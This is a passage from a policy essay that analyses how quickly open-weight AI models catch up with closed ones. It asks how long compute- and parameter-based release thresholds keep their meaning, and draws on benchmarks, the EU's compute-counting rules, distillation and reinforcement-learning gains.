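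It then fitted one trend to the best open models within those limits and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the lag between them. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the four results are not independent.

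In the same data, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% in July 2025. GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% ten months later. If Epoch AI's unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is right, Phi-3 Medium has less than a hundredth as many.

Part of this catch-up comes from better hardware, which raised the size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters during the period, so the lag would be somewhat longer under a fixed parameter threshold. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Despite these caveats, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) drew the policy conclusion that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in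 less than a year.

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 cover open models of any size. Since January, the best of them have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the ECI, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on December 3, and the best American one 177 days behind. The lag also varies by ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the top open model on a cybersecurity version of the ECI matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

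These numbers are weak evidence about a size threshold, because the largest open models now have a trillion parameters or more. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* is more relevant because it holds the hardware fixed. Its test machine, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, could run an open model scoring 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and one scoring 47 two years later. But the newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fitted only because someone had compressed many of its weights to about two bits. Compression leaves room for more parameters in the same memory, so holding memory fixed does not hold the parameter count fixed.

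The closest thing to a 2026 update of Epoch AI's estimate for a single gaming card is a result from a tool-use benchmark, discussed below. A 26-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 on it about nine months after GPT-5 came out, which is within Epoch AI's original range.

### Facts that have to be stored

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that the Densing Law applies to only part of what a model does. Li separates procedural skill, such as reasoning, parsing text, following instructions and using tools, from factual knowledge. Better training can pack more procedural skill into the same number of parameters, because one general method solves many problems. But no general method gives the year an obscure bridge opened, so a model has to store it.

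A model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. Li cites two studies, which found capacities of about 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, and works with a range of 2 to 4. Recording a founding year that could be any year from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such years. The real number would be far lower, because the parameters must also store which institution each year belongs to, as well as the model's language and reasoning skills. Another study that Li cites estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters.

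Small models may still be improving at recall despite the limit, because a model well short of its capacity could store more with a better training method. Li therefore tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size.

The test has 1,400 factual questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of a university, museum or sports club. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Li set the levels using a ladder of six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question gets the level of the first model on the ladder to answer it correctly. The overall score is the average share of correct answers across the seven levels.

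For 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted

score = α × log10(N) + β

where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points, and size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores.

Li then added each model's release date to the equation, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. In this version, a model ten times larger scores 0.149 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a new model would match one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Doubling the size adds 0.149 × log10(2) ≈ 0.045, so scores at a fixed size would rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 0.15 a year. The measured trend was +0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so it could be zero.

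Converted to density, +0.0013 a month means that a model's effective size for factual recall grows about 1.3× a year, or about 1.8× at the top of the interval. By comparison, the Densing Law's rate is 11× a year.

There are good reasons to treat the study with some caution. Li, who works at Pine AI, is the only author and had a coding agent run the experiments and write the paper. Outside readers found that the scoring in an earlier version didn't match its description. Li changed the scoring and removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong, most of them about people or places that share a name. The study's estimates of the size of closed models depend heavily on such choices, but the time trend stayed within 0.002 a month of zero in every version of the regression that Li reports.

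Two other problems could hide some real progress. Newer models often decline to answer obscure questions, and Li scores a refusal as a wrong answer. The regression also tracks the average model of each size, whereas the Densing Law tracks the best. A fair comparison would track the best recall at each size over time. Still, the difference between 1.3× and 11× is probably too large for these problems to explain.

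Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law, but it seems only to limit the law's scope, because four of the five benchmarks behind the law test reasoning, mathematics or programming, and none tests recall of obscure facts. Li's comparison with scores that developers published for their own models supports this reading. The table gives the yearly gain at a fixed model size, converted from Li's monthly figures.

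| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Yearly gain at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions across many subjects | 25 | 10 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions across many subjects | 30 | 7 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.4 points |

The gains are largest on the benchmarks that depend most on reasoning and close to zero on SimpleQA, though that row covers only ten models. MMLU, which is meant to test knowledge, falls in between because better reasoning helps a model rule out wrong options, and many of the facts tested are common enough for a small model to store.

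A parameter limit on open release therefore still keeps out models with the broadest factual recall. Models below the limit can become much better at reasoning and programming, but their size roughly determines how much they can recall. The limit would have to count total parameters, however. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token. Li found that the total number predicts factual recall better than the active number (it explains 67% of the variation, against 41%), so a threshold that counted only active parameters would let through models with much more knowledge.

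The storage limit also restricts how many fields a model can cover more than how much it can hold about any one of them. A million specialist facts at 9 bits each take nine million bits, less than half a percent of what a one-billion-parameter model can hold. Even if each fact takes ten times as many bits, a developer could fit a great deal about one field, such as biology, into a small model by training it mainly on that field and giving up knowledge of others.

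### Looking facts up

A model doesn't need to store facts that it can find by searching the web or a downloaded archive, and the archive doesn't count towards a parameter limit. Li cites earlier research in which models failed to recall less popular facts but answered correctly once they could retrieve documents.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested three large open models and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, with and without tools, on questions that require drawing conclusions from medical research. Tools improved the factual accuracy of all four models, with the largest gain for GLM-5.2, one of the large models. Qwen3.5-9B should have gained the most if its main weakness were missing facts, so it seems to struggle partly with using what it finds. The researchers caution that the models may have seen some of the test material in training, which would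 inflate their scores and could also distort the gains.

*Archi* (2026) provides similar evidence from an assistant built for the CMS experiment, a particle detector at CERN. The assistant retrieves documents before it answers. A version that searched repeatedly gave better answers than one that searched once, though it took longer. The best open Qwen model, which ran on local chips, did as well as GPT-5.3, a closed model released about four months earlier. Based on human ratings, it trailed the newer GPT-5.5 by 0.25 points on one comparison and 0.36 on another. Both models could use retrieved documents, so the remaining gap presumably comes from how well they searched and used the results.

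Search depends on skills that the smallest models lack. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the 0.9-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model beat Qwen3.5-2B, a model twice its size, at mathematics and programming. But it fell behind on GPQA Diamond and on function calling, which means issuing correctly formed commands to outside tools such as a search engine. A model that makes mistakes in function calling can't reliably look up what it doesn't know.

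Retrieved text also takes up memory. Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters for an RTX 5090 assumed 8,000 tokens of context. With 20,000 tokens, about the average output of a reasoning model in 2025, the cache that holds the context grows from under 7 to about 15 GiB. By the same calculation, the largest model that fits drops to roughly 25 billion parameters. There are ways to shrink the cache, but a small model that has to read many documents may need to be even smaller.

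Search probably makes up for most of the published facts that a small model lacks and a short query can find. It helps less when the model has to notice without being asked that a fact is relevant, because a model can't search for something it has no reason to look for.

### Is a small model that matches an older one as general?

A small model that reaches the score of an older, larger one may still be weaker at many other things. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54% from the previous June. But on LM Arena, Phi-4 had a rating of 1,258, and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1,340. A gap of 82 points means that users would prefer Claude's answer about 62% of the time. Phi-4 was even slightly below GPT-4's 1,275 from June 2023, although GPT-4 scored only 31% on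 GPQA Diamond.

This doesn't prove that Microsoft tuned Phi-4 for the test, because a model can be good at science questions and worse at everything else. Either way, anyone who judged Phi-4 by GPQA Diamond would have overestimated its general ability. Ratings based on user votes can also mislead. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had the same Arena rating as OpenAI's o3-mini (1,363) but scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 77% for o3-mini.

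The choice of benchmark matters for large open models too. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index in a straight line until it reached zero on that date. He didn't believe the forecast, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement was in programming. On the forecast date, Raschka still put the best open model about three months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to using any single set of tests for the whole history, because each benchmark reflects what people wanted from models at the time. They argue that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, despite the attention it received. By contrast,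 they say, the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and agent tasks as the closed models that earn Anthropic its revenue.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) is the most direct test of small models. It compared 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters against GPT-5 on 30 tasks that require following instructions and using tools. The tasks use an invented database, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, and every model received the same instructions. Across 16,542 runs scored as pass or fail, the best open model overall was Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, which passed 60.0% of its runs, while GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Gemma 4 was also about 15 times cheaper per passed task when it ran on a desktop Mac.

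The overall tie hides differences between the six kinds of task.

| Task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| Use one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Use two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| Choose the next step from an earlier result | 53% | 51% |
| Combine several sources and resolve conflicts | 40% | 42% |
| Plan up to ten steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |

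All of GPT-5's failures on the simplest tasks came from one incident summary, where it used technical terms that the automatic checker didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee defend the result by pointing out that smaller models passed the same check. Still, GPT-5 leads by about three points on average over the other five kinds of task. Most kinds of task also had only 45 paired runs, which is too few to tell whether the two models are really equal on the three in the middle.

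The difference is clearest in long planning, but the evidence is thin because the test had only five such tasks. GPT-5 passed 10% of the time, and Ministral 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, passed 16%, though the difference could be chance. Ten steps is also short for an agent. The test can therefore show that small models are good at the routine parts of agent work, but it can't measure how they compare with large ones on a task that takes hours.

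Other results from 2026 suggest that small models do worse as tasks get longer or more realistic. *Staying on Task* tested eight open models, several with around 30 to 35 billion parameters, on tasks of up to a nominal 128,000 tokens, and found that accuracy fell as the context grew. The nominal length includes more than the input: a 32,000-token task contained 16,000 tokens of input. The researchers told the models not to reason before answering and switched reasoning off where they could, so users would probably see better results. They also left out closed models, which often refused the tasks or stopped early, so the study doesn't show whether larger models would have lost less accuracy.

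In 2026, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compared two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with frontier models on 729 tasks in business software. Both open models completed fewer tasks than the frontier models, at about a tenth of the cost per task. All the models did best when they could issue commands directly in a terminal, so small models benefit from the same working methods as large ones.

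Small models are improving quickly at programming. The K2-Horizon developers report that their models with 7 and 3.7 billion parameters beat other open models of similar size by wide margins on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. But these comparisons don't include large models, and the benchmark is doubtful. OpenAI found flawed test cases in 59.4% of the SWE-bench problems it audited, according to Karmakar and Chatterjee.

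Average scores also don't show how reliable a model is. Karmakar and Chatterjee looked for the smallest open model that they could be confident would pass a given share of its runs. For a pass rate of 80%, a 4-billion-parameter model was enough for following instructions, and a 3-billion model was enough for using one tool. No open model met the 80% target for using two tools in sequence, though one with 2 billion parameters met a 70% target. On the three harder kinds of task, no model of any size up to 32 billion met even a 60% target. Open models are still quite limited at one billion parameters, the mark that the EU's AI Act uses for general-purpose models. A 0.6-billion model passed 80% of its runs on tasks without tools, though its true rate could be as low as 73%, and no model under 3 billion met the 80% target on tasks that need a tool.

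## Which gains does a count of training compute miss?

Most estimates of falling training compute count only the compute used to train the model itself. Epoch AI, whose figures underlie several of them, adds up a model's pretraining and post-training compute but leaves out other uses, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). But part of a model's ability can come from compute used on a different model, or from compute a user adds later. A developer can therefore honestly report a total below a threshold for a model whose abilities depended on another model's training run far above it.

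How much a count of training compute misses depends on what regulators tell developers to include, and there is no agreed standard. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run.

### What developers have to count in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines set different rules for counting compute toward the EU's two thresholds. For the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release. The guidelines list examples of what to include and leave out.

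| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training another model whose weights the developer builds on or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a stronger model to distil from | No |
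| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Research whose only product is what the staff learned | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

Developers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and they report the figure themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking these figures or of detecting whether distillation or fine-tuning had been used to get around a threshold.

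### Distillation

Ordinary pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the actual next token in a text more likely. Distillation trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next. A developer who can't see them can still train the student on text generated by the teacher.

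Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, notes that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a compressed version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Including BERT's own training brings the total to 103%, plus the compute used to run BERT during distillation. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the larger model has already been trained.

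The same problem arises with Meta's Llama 4 family, at a scale where the legal thresholds apply. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of Scout and Maverick and previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it held back because it was still training. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for each token. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters. Meta "codistilled" Maverick from Behemoth, meaning that Maverick learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. Maverick's training combined the actual next tokens with Behemoth's probabilities, in proportions that changed during training.

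The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a rough estimate of each model's training compute. Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion training tokens, took around 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold. Behemoth took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, according to the online post *llama does not look good 4 anything*.

Running the teacher also takes substantial compute. About a third of training compute goes into the forward pass, in which a model reads a token and makes its prediction. Running Behemoth over all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens would therefore have taken about 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost six times the compute used to train Maverick itself, and it exceeds the EU threshold on its own.

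Meta avoided most of this computation. Capacity Media's *Meet Meta's Llama 4* quotes Meta's explanation that codistillation during pretraining let the two models' training share Behemoth's forward passes for most of Maverick's data. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for new data. Under the Commission's guidelines, the shared passes presumably belong to Behemoth's training and don't count toward Maverick's. The separate ones probably do, because they resemble private synthetic data, although the guidelines don't mention probabilities. The new data were less than half of the total, so the separate passes took under 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Maverick stays below 10^25 whether or not they count. If Behemoth's training were included, Maverick's total would exceed 5 × 10^25.

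A student could still fall under the stricter rules if it counted as a later stage of its teacher, because it would then share the teacher's classification. The guidelines treat everything a company develops from a large pretraining run as the same model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It isn't clear whether this could apply to a student like Maverick, which had its own pretraining run.

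Llama 4 shows how training compute is counted, but not how much Maverick gained from distillation from Behemoth. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists the details of the distillation among the things Meta did not disclose, and measuring the gain would require training a second Maverick without Behemoth.

Counting the teacher's training compute in full would cause problems. Ten students of one teacher would each be assigned the compute of the same training run, although none of them may be as capable as the teacher. Developers who distil another company's closed model usually don't know how much compute it took to train. Public web pages also contain plenty of AI-written text, so a strict rule could assign a frontier model's compute to nearly every new small model, leaving the open tier almost empty. Still, the present treatment is uneven, because a developer who builds on another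 model's weights must count all the compute behind them, while one who trains on the same model's outputs counts none of it.

### Synthetic data

Microsoft's phi-4 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, and calls this a relatively extreme example. If the data stayed private, the European Commission would count this compute toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Biden order did not cover it.

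A 25% correction is small for a FLOP threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it equals about five weeks of progress. The compute used to train GPT-4o, which no rule attributes to phi-4, is probably the larger omission. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, a practical reason unrelated to how much such data help.

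Developers also use models in ways that are harder to classify as data generation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 learned partly in practice environments that other models had written, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models also sort and filter training text, and expand simple mathematics problems into separate reasoning steps. These uses might take little compute and still change what a model learns, so Epoch AI doubts that a more careful count of FLOP would capture their effect.

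### Reinforcement learning

Unlike with distillation, the developer's own compute for reinforcement learning counts toward the total, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than a FLOP of pretraining. Counting the two equally made little difference when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then took 90–99% of all training compute.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, which had additional training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pretraining would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, so the comparison assumes this. Part of the gain also comes from o1 reasoning for longer when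 answering.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner measurement because it is one model tested before and after reinforcement learning. It solved 10% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, at the start of that training and 71% after 8,000 steps. The training used about a fifth of the compute that DeepSeek had spent on pretraining the base model. Both results are for mathematics and science, where a computer can check answers easily, and they provide little evidence about gains in other fields.

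The EU's count also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, although the quality of their scores strongly affects what the main model learns. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Gains this large from so little compute may not last. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. Starting from a tenth of pretraining compute, reasoning training needs only one tenfold increase to match it. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole training budget, and each further gain adds noticeably to the total. Epoch AI worries that returns might stay high even then, so a model trained with a fraction of the threshold compute could far exceed the capabilities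 the threshold was meant to catch. In either case, later developers can use the method on a small model with a modest amount of compute, though it works well only on a strong base model.

### Compute spent after release

A count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. For a dense model with 30 billion parameters, generating one token takes roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP. At that rate, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering uses about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, around a billionth of a 10^24 FLOP training run. A hundred attempts at the same problem would still use only about a ten-millionth. Across all the users of a popular model, the compute for answering can exceed the compute for training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, but each user needs only a tiny share of it.

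Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the 10^25 threshold may miss the source of a reasoning model's capabilities unless regulators interpret compute "used for training" quite broadly. Caputo was writing when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, and expected the link between scale and ability to weaken. The threshold has this problem even if larger pretraining runs keep producing better models. Caputo also notes that the Act regulates models, while much of the risk may come from larger systems built around them. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code gives the underlying model tools that make it a far better programmer without additional training compute.

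Fine-tuning by other people after release does involve training. Under EU rules, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold, which most fine-tuning won't reach. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a similar limit of 3 × 10^25 operations.

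The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that much smaller ones can too. R1-Zero's improvement from 10% to 71% took a fifth of the pretraining compute, and o1's probably took under a tenth. The rule for outside companies did not apply because DeepSeek and OpenAI were changing their own models, but the same changes by another company would ordinarily have fallen below a third.

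This matters more for a release threshold than for a law that imposes duties. The EU can still apply its duties to a company that modifies a model, whereas a release threshold applies once, when the developer publishes the model. After that, anyone can train it further, and nobody tracks the total compute. A regulator who wanted the threshold to reflect the models people will end up with would need to account for later fine-tuning when setting it.

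### Would catch-up slow without stronger closed models?

Distillation also suggests a reply to the argument against fixed thresholds. If small models improve mainly by learning from stronger closed ones, catch-up should slow once the closed models stop advancing or their developers withhold the outputs. On this view, extrapolating today's rates assumes that small models will keep learning from stronger ones, which policy could prevent.

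If closed models merely stopped advancing, that would not help much, because open models could still learn from the existing ones and the compute needed to match them could keep falling. With nothing stronger to learn from, open models might level off near the closed models' abilities. A release threshold is supposed to keep those abilities closed.

Withholding outputs would affect catch-up more directly, but it would be hard to do completely because companies that sell answers have to show them to customers. Developers can also use large open models, some with a trillion parameters or more, as teachers, and nobody can withdraw those models. They would become less useful over time if a threshold kept developers from publishing stronger ones.

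The pretraining estimate of about 3× a year comes closest to a rate of catch-up without distillation, though it also leaves out post-training. The critic who debated MIRI's higher figure agreed that these omissions make 3× too low as an estimate of catch-up. If distillation explained the entire difference between 3× and the central figure of 10×, any given fall in compute would take ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 times as long without it. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because reinforcement learning and other post-training also account for some of the difference and don't require a closed teacher. So even if the reply is right, a threshold would last roughly twice as long at best, and the underlying trend would remain.

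There is some direct evidence that models can improve without a larger teacher. According to Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without using a bigger or costlier model at any stage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly outperformed GPT-4, though Epoch AI thinks its training compute was similar, at around 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is only one model, and a leading laboratory may find it easier to do without a teacher than a small developer would. Xiao and colleagues also found that most of the distilled or pruned models they checked were no denser than the originals, which counts against distillation as the main cause of progress in small models.

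Researchers disagree about whether distilled models belong in efficiency estimates. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because they wanted to know how a model's capability depends on the compute of its final training run, and a teacher model adds compute from outside that run. MIRI's Scher kept them in. The choice made little difference to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which was 6× a year without distilled models and 5× with them. The results for the models with the best methods at each date also changed little. The estimate based on the first Llama family went from 8× to 9×, and those based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 stayed at 4× and 30×.

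The similarity between the two results is weak evidence that distillation has little effect on the estimates. Ho and colleagues explain that laboratories often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5, for example, and many recent models probably learned from unknown amounts of synthetic data. The group meant to exclude distilled models therefore likely contains some, which would make the two results similar even if distillation had a large effect. The intervals are also too wide to show a modest difference.

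An estimate of how fast a fixed threshold erodes should include distilled models and count only the compute used in their own training, because that is roughly how the EU counts. Predicting what would happen without closed teacher models would require excluding the distilled models, but nobody has a reliable list of them.

China's AI companies offer a partial test of how much distillation helps, since their best models are mostly open and American companies have tried to stop them from learning from closed ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of these companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Two months later, in the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models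 have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The advisory's accusation is evidence that distillation is common, but not of how much it helps. Neither view in the Reuters report includes an estimate of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without American outputs, and both sides have an interest in the answer. If the US official is right, cutting off access could slow catch-up by close to the factor of two calculated above. The other account implies a smaller effect. In either case, the Chinese companies would keep the open models they already have and their own reinforcement learning methods.

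## How long does a fixed threshold keep its meaning, and does it matter when it slips?

A fixed threshold keeps a capability out of the open tier until somebody can train a model with that capability using less compute than the threshold allows. The rate of catch-up progress gives a rough date for this. As before, T is the threshold and r is the factor by which the least compute needed falls each year. If the first model to show the capability took F0 operations, the capability fits under the threshold when

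F0 / r^t = T

which gives

t = ln(F0 / T) / ln r

Suppose a company reaches a new capability with 10^26 FLOP and the release threshold is 10^24. The ratio F0 / T is 100, and ln 100 is about 4.61. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, ln r is about 1.10, and the requirement drops to the threshold after 4.2 years. This takes 2.6 years at 6×, exactly two years at 10× (the central figure for catch-up), 1.5 years at 20× and 1.1 years at 60×. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, starting from the same 10^26 FLOP.

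| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold 10^25 | Threshold 10^24 | Threshold 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20× | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The 3× rate is the older estimate for pretraining, and 6× is Ho and colleagues' figure for flagship models. The 20× rate is the overall estimate by Scher at MIRI, and 60× is Scher's highest average.

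The date depends on F0 and T only through the logarithm of their ratio. Lowering a threshold tenfold therefore always delays the date by 25 months if efficiency improves 3× a year, 12 months at 10× and under 7 months at 60×. For the same reason, an error in the compute estimate has a limited effect. If the first model used twice as much compute as outsiders believed, the date moves by less than four months at 10×. The rate matters much more, since going from 3× to 60× cuts the time to every date in the table by almost three quarters.

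Under the formula, a fixed threshold T must be F0 / r^5 to keep a 10^26 FLOP capability closed for five years. That is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency improves 3× a year, 10^21 at 10× and 3 × 10^19 at 20×. A single A100 chip performs 10^21 operations in about five weeks and 3 × 10^19 in little more than a day. So unless progress is close to the slow end of the estimates, a fixed threshold that lasts five years would have to block the release of nearly every useful language model.

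### The same calculation for size

For a threshold on parameters, the doubling time of capability density takes the place of r. Suppose a model with one trillion parameters is the first to show a capability, and the threshold allows the release of models with up to 32 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 1,000 / 32 ≈ 31 times as much capability per parameter to match it, which takes about five doublings (log2 31.25 ≈ 4.97). At 3.5 months per doubling, that takes about 17 months.

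But that rate comes from the benchmarks behind the Densing Law, which mostly test reasoning, mathematics and programming. Li's data on obscure facts implied that effective size for recall grows only about 1.3× a year. At that rate the same 31-fold gap takes 13 years to close, or about 6 years at the top of Li's interval. A parameter threshold that stops separating good reasoners from bad ones after a year and a half could still separate models by breadth of factual knowledge for much longer.

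If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a model with about 15 billion should need roughly two years to match it. Phi-3 Medium, which is about that size, matched GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score in ten months, but Phi-4 was still slightly behind GPT-4 on LM Arena after eighteen months. The 17-month figure is therefore probably too long for skills that narrow benchmarks measure, but may be about right for general usefulness.

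For compute, GPT-4 has the longest history. Scher estimated that the training compute needed to match its score on the Artificial Analysis index fell 8.6× a year, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A release threshold of 10^24 FLOP, set in the month GPT-4 came out, would have kept models with that score out of the open tier for 13 to 21 months, and a legislature can easily take that long to pass a law. This range is fitted to past data and doesn't test the formula, so it indicates only the rough scale.

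### How far to trust the dates

Scher's rates come from about two and a half years of data, so any date more than two or three years away is an extrapolation beyond what anyone has observed. This makes the table's four- and six-year entries the least reliable, even though they come from the slowest and longest-established rate.

The formula also assumes that r is the same at every scale, but many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25 FLOP. A developer matching an old 10^25 FLOP model would get most of the 4× reduction, while one working near 10^20 FLOP would get almost none. The compute needed for a capability would then fall quickly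 at first and more slowly as it got lower.

This could change the dates a good deal. Suppose r is 10 until the compute needed for a capability has fallen from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and 3 after that. The compute needed falls to a 10^24 threshold after 1.0 + 2.1 = 3.1 years, compared with two years at a constant 10×. At the 2.2× a year that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 10^23 FLOP, each further tenfold fall would take 2.9 years.

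The experiments summarized in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggest that progress comes in jumps. Two changes account for 91% of the efficiency gains when extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The first was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the second was a better balance between model size and training data, after researchers found that earlier scaling laws had made models too large for their data. Neither change can be repeated. If later progress follows the same pattern, the compute needed for a given capability might barely move for some time and then drop sharply, so an average rate would be a poor guide to any particular year. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett mentions a more extreme possibility, which he calls speculative, that a new and far more efficient way of building AI could make compute thresholds obsolete.

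The choice of F0 matters too, because the first model to reach a score may have used more compute than it needed, as the critic of MIRI's analysis said of Grok 3. At 10× a year, the formula gives more than eight months for the fivefold fall from Grok 4 to GPT-5, which took one month. The rate and the starting point therefore have to match. Scher's faster rates already include the quick drop after a wasteful first model, so they should be paired with the compute that model actually used. Anyone who starts from an efficient model should use a slower rate.

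The formula gives the earliest date on which a developer could train such a model, but someone must still train it and publish the weights. Companies may keep their best methods secret, which delays publication. A release threshold has the opposite effect, because it gives developers who want to publish a reason to make models trained just below the threshold as capable as possible. Fine-tuning can also give open models a capability before any open model is released with it.

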